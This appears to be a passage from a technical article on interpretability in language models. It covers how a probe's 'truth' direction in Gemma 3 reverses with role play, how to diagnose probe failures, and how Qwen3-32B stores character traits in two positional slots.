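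The reversals seem to follow the role the model is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The margin changed much less when the model had written a science-fiction story at the user's request, even one about a language model becoming conscious. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so testing a small model could miss it. These results come from a small number of conversations.

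The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, at the token just before the answer, that pushed the model towards "yes" when added in an empty context. Adding the same direction after the chakra conversation pushed the model towards "no". After the consciousness conversation it still pushed towards "yes", so testing a direction in one long conversation doesn't show that it will work in another. This direction comes from a different token than the one used for the margin, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the factuality direction.

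### Telling the explanations apart

A probe can fail in a new context for several reasons, each of which needs a different check. The direction may have been mislabeled from the start, the model may represent the concept along a different direction in the new context, or the probe may have relied on a correlate present only in its training texts.

| Explanation | Check | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
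| Wrong label | Keep the direction and relabel the texts with its suspected real meaning | It predicts the new labels in both contexts |
| The concept moved | Fit a new probe in the new context and patch along its direction | It works on unseen texts there, differs from the old direction and changes the output as predicted |
| The probe learned a correlate | Fit a probe on texts where the concept and the correlate vary independently | One direction now works in both contexts |

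A probe fitted in the new context can pick up a new correlate, so it needs the same controls as the original probe. Patching is important here because a low cosine similarity alone proves little, as Nabi's two directions near layer 15 show.

In the Gemma experiments, the concept probably didn't just move to a new direction, because the old one still separated true from false answers to general questions in the same conversations. Training on opposite-day prompts effectively tested whether the old direction tracked a correlate of truth. The resulting direction worked with and without the opposite-day instruction, but failed in role play. The best remaining explanation seems to be that the direction was mislabelled and tracks something like "true according to the current role". One could test this by relabelling each answer according to what the character would claim.

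The direction may also track what the model itself takes to be true, with the conversation changing its judgement. This explanation fits the scripted argument less well, because the margin there changed with every speaker. The role explanation doesn't account for every result either. When Lampinen and colleagues added a turn in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin on chakra questions partly recovered, but the margin on general questions shrank, even though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

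Whichever explanation is right, a lie detector built on this direction would fail in such conversations. Testing it on more general questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because it still works on those.

### One trait in two formats

A model can also store a fact along two directions at once. After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", it may hold Alice's height in the stream at the words about Bob as well as those about her. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether the model stores the fact in the same format in both places. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Four sentences per character hinted at one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. They took the stream vectors at the full stops, from layer 45 of 64.

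At every full stop, their probe had to name the trait of each character described so far. It combined K linear classifiers, which they call slots:

p = softmax(α₁W₁ᵀh + … + α_K W_Kᵀh).

The probe also learned the weights α, which determine how much each slot counts for a given character at a given position. It was right 29.7% of the time with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. One slot specialised in the character under discussion and another in the previous character. Their weights had a correlation of only 0.11. The two slots also differed in which traits they represented as similar, so one isn't a rotated copy of the other.

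Separate ordinary probes for each character and position showed a similar pattern of accuracy, which suggests that the pattern was not a product of the unusual probe. A second slot also raised accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B, from 29.7% to 46.6%. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the same two slots appeared, and neither was specific to one speaker.

The model uses both formats, but for different questions. In one experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model which character came after Alice. Patching the words about the characters that followed moved the model towards the other prompt's answer, as expected if Bob's words hold the information that Alice came before him. In another experiment, the model had to say whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Steering along a previous-character direction at the input to the MLPs made it more likely to say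 that some did.

When the question was whether anyone on the list was tall, patching the words about Alice changed the answer, but patching the words about Bob had almost no effect. A probe could have read Alice's trait from the words about Bob, but the model didn't use it from there to answer. A failed patch on one question is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses a direction, and a successful patch doesn't show that the information is available for every purpose.

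One of the two directions stands for "the character under discussion is tall" and the other for "the previous character is tall", so "tall" would be the wrong label for both. Each seems to keep its meaning as the text moves from one character to the next. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that the usual way of labelling SAE entries could easily miss the difference, because it relies on the words near the strongest activations. An entry for "the previous character is tall" would be most active in sentences about a different character, who might be short.
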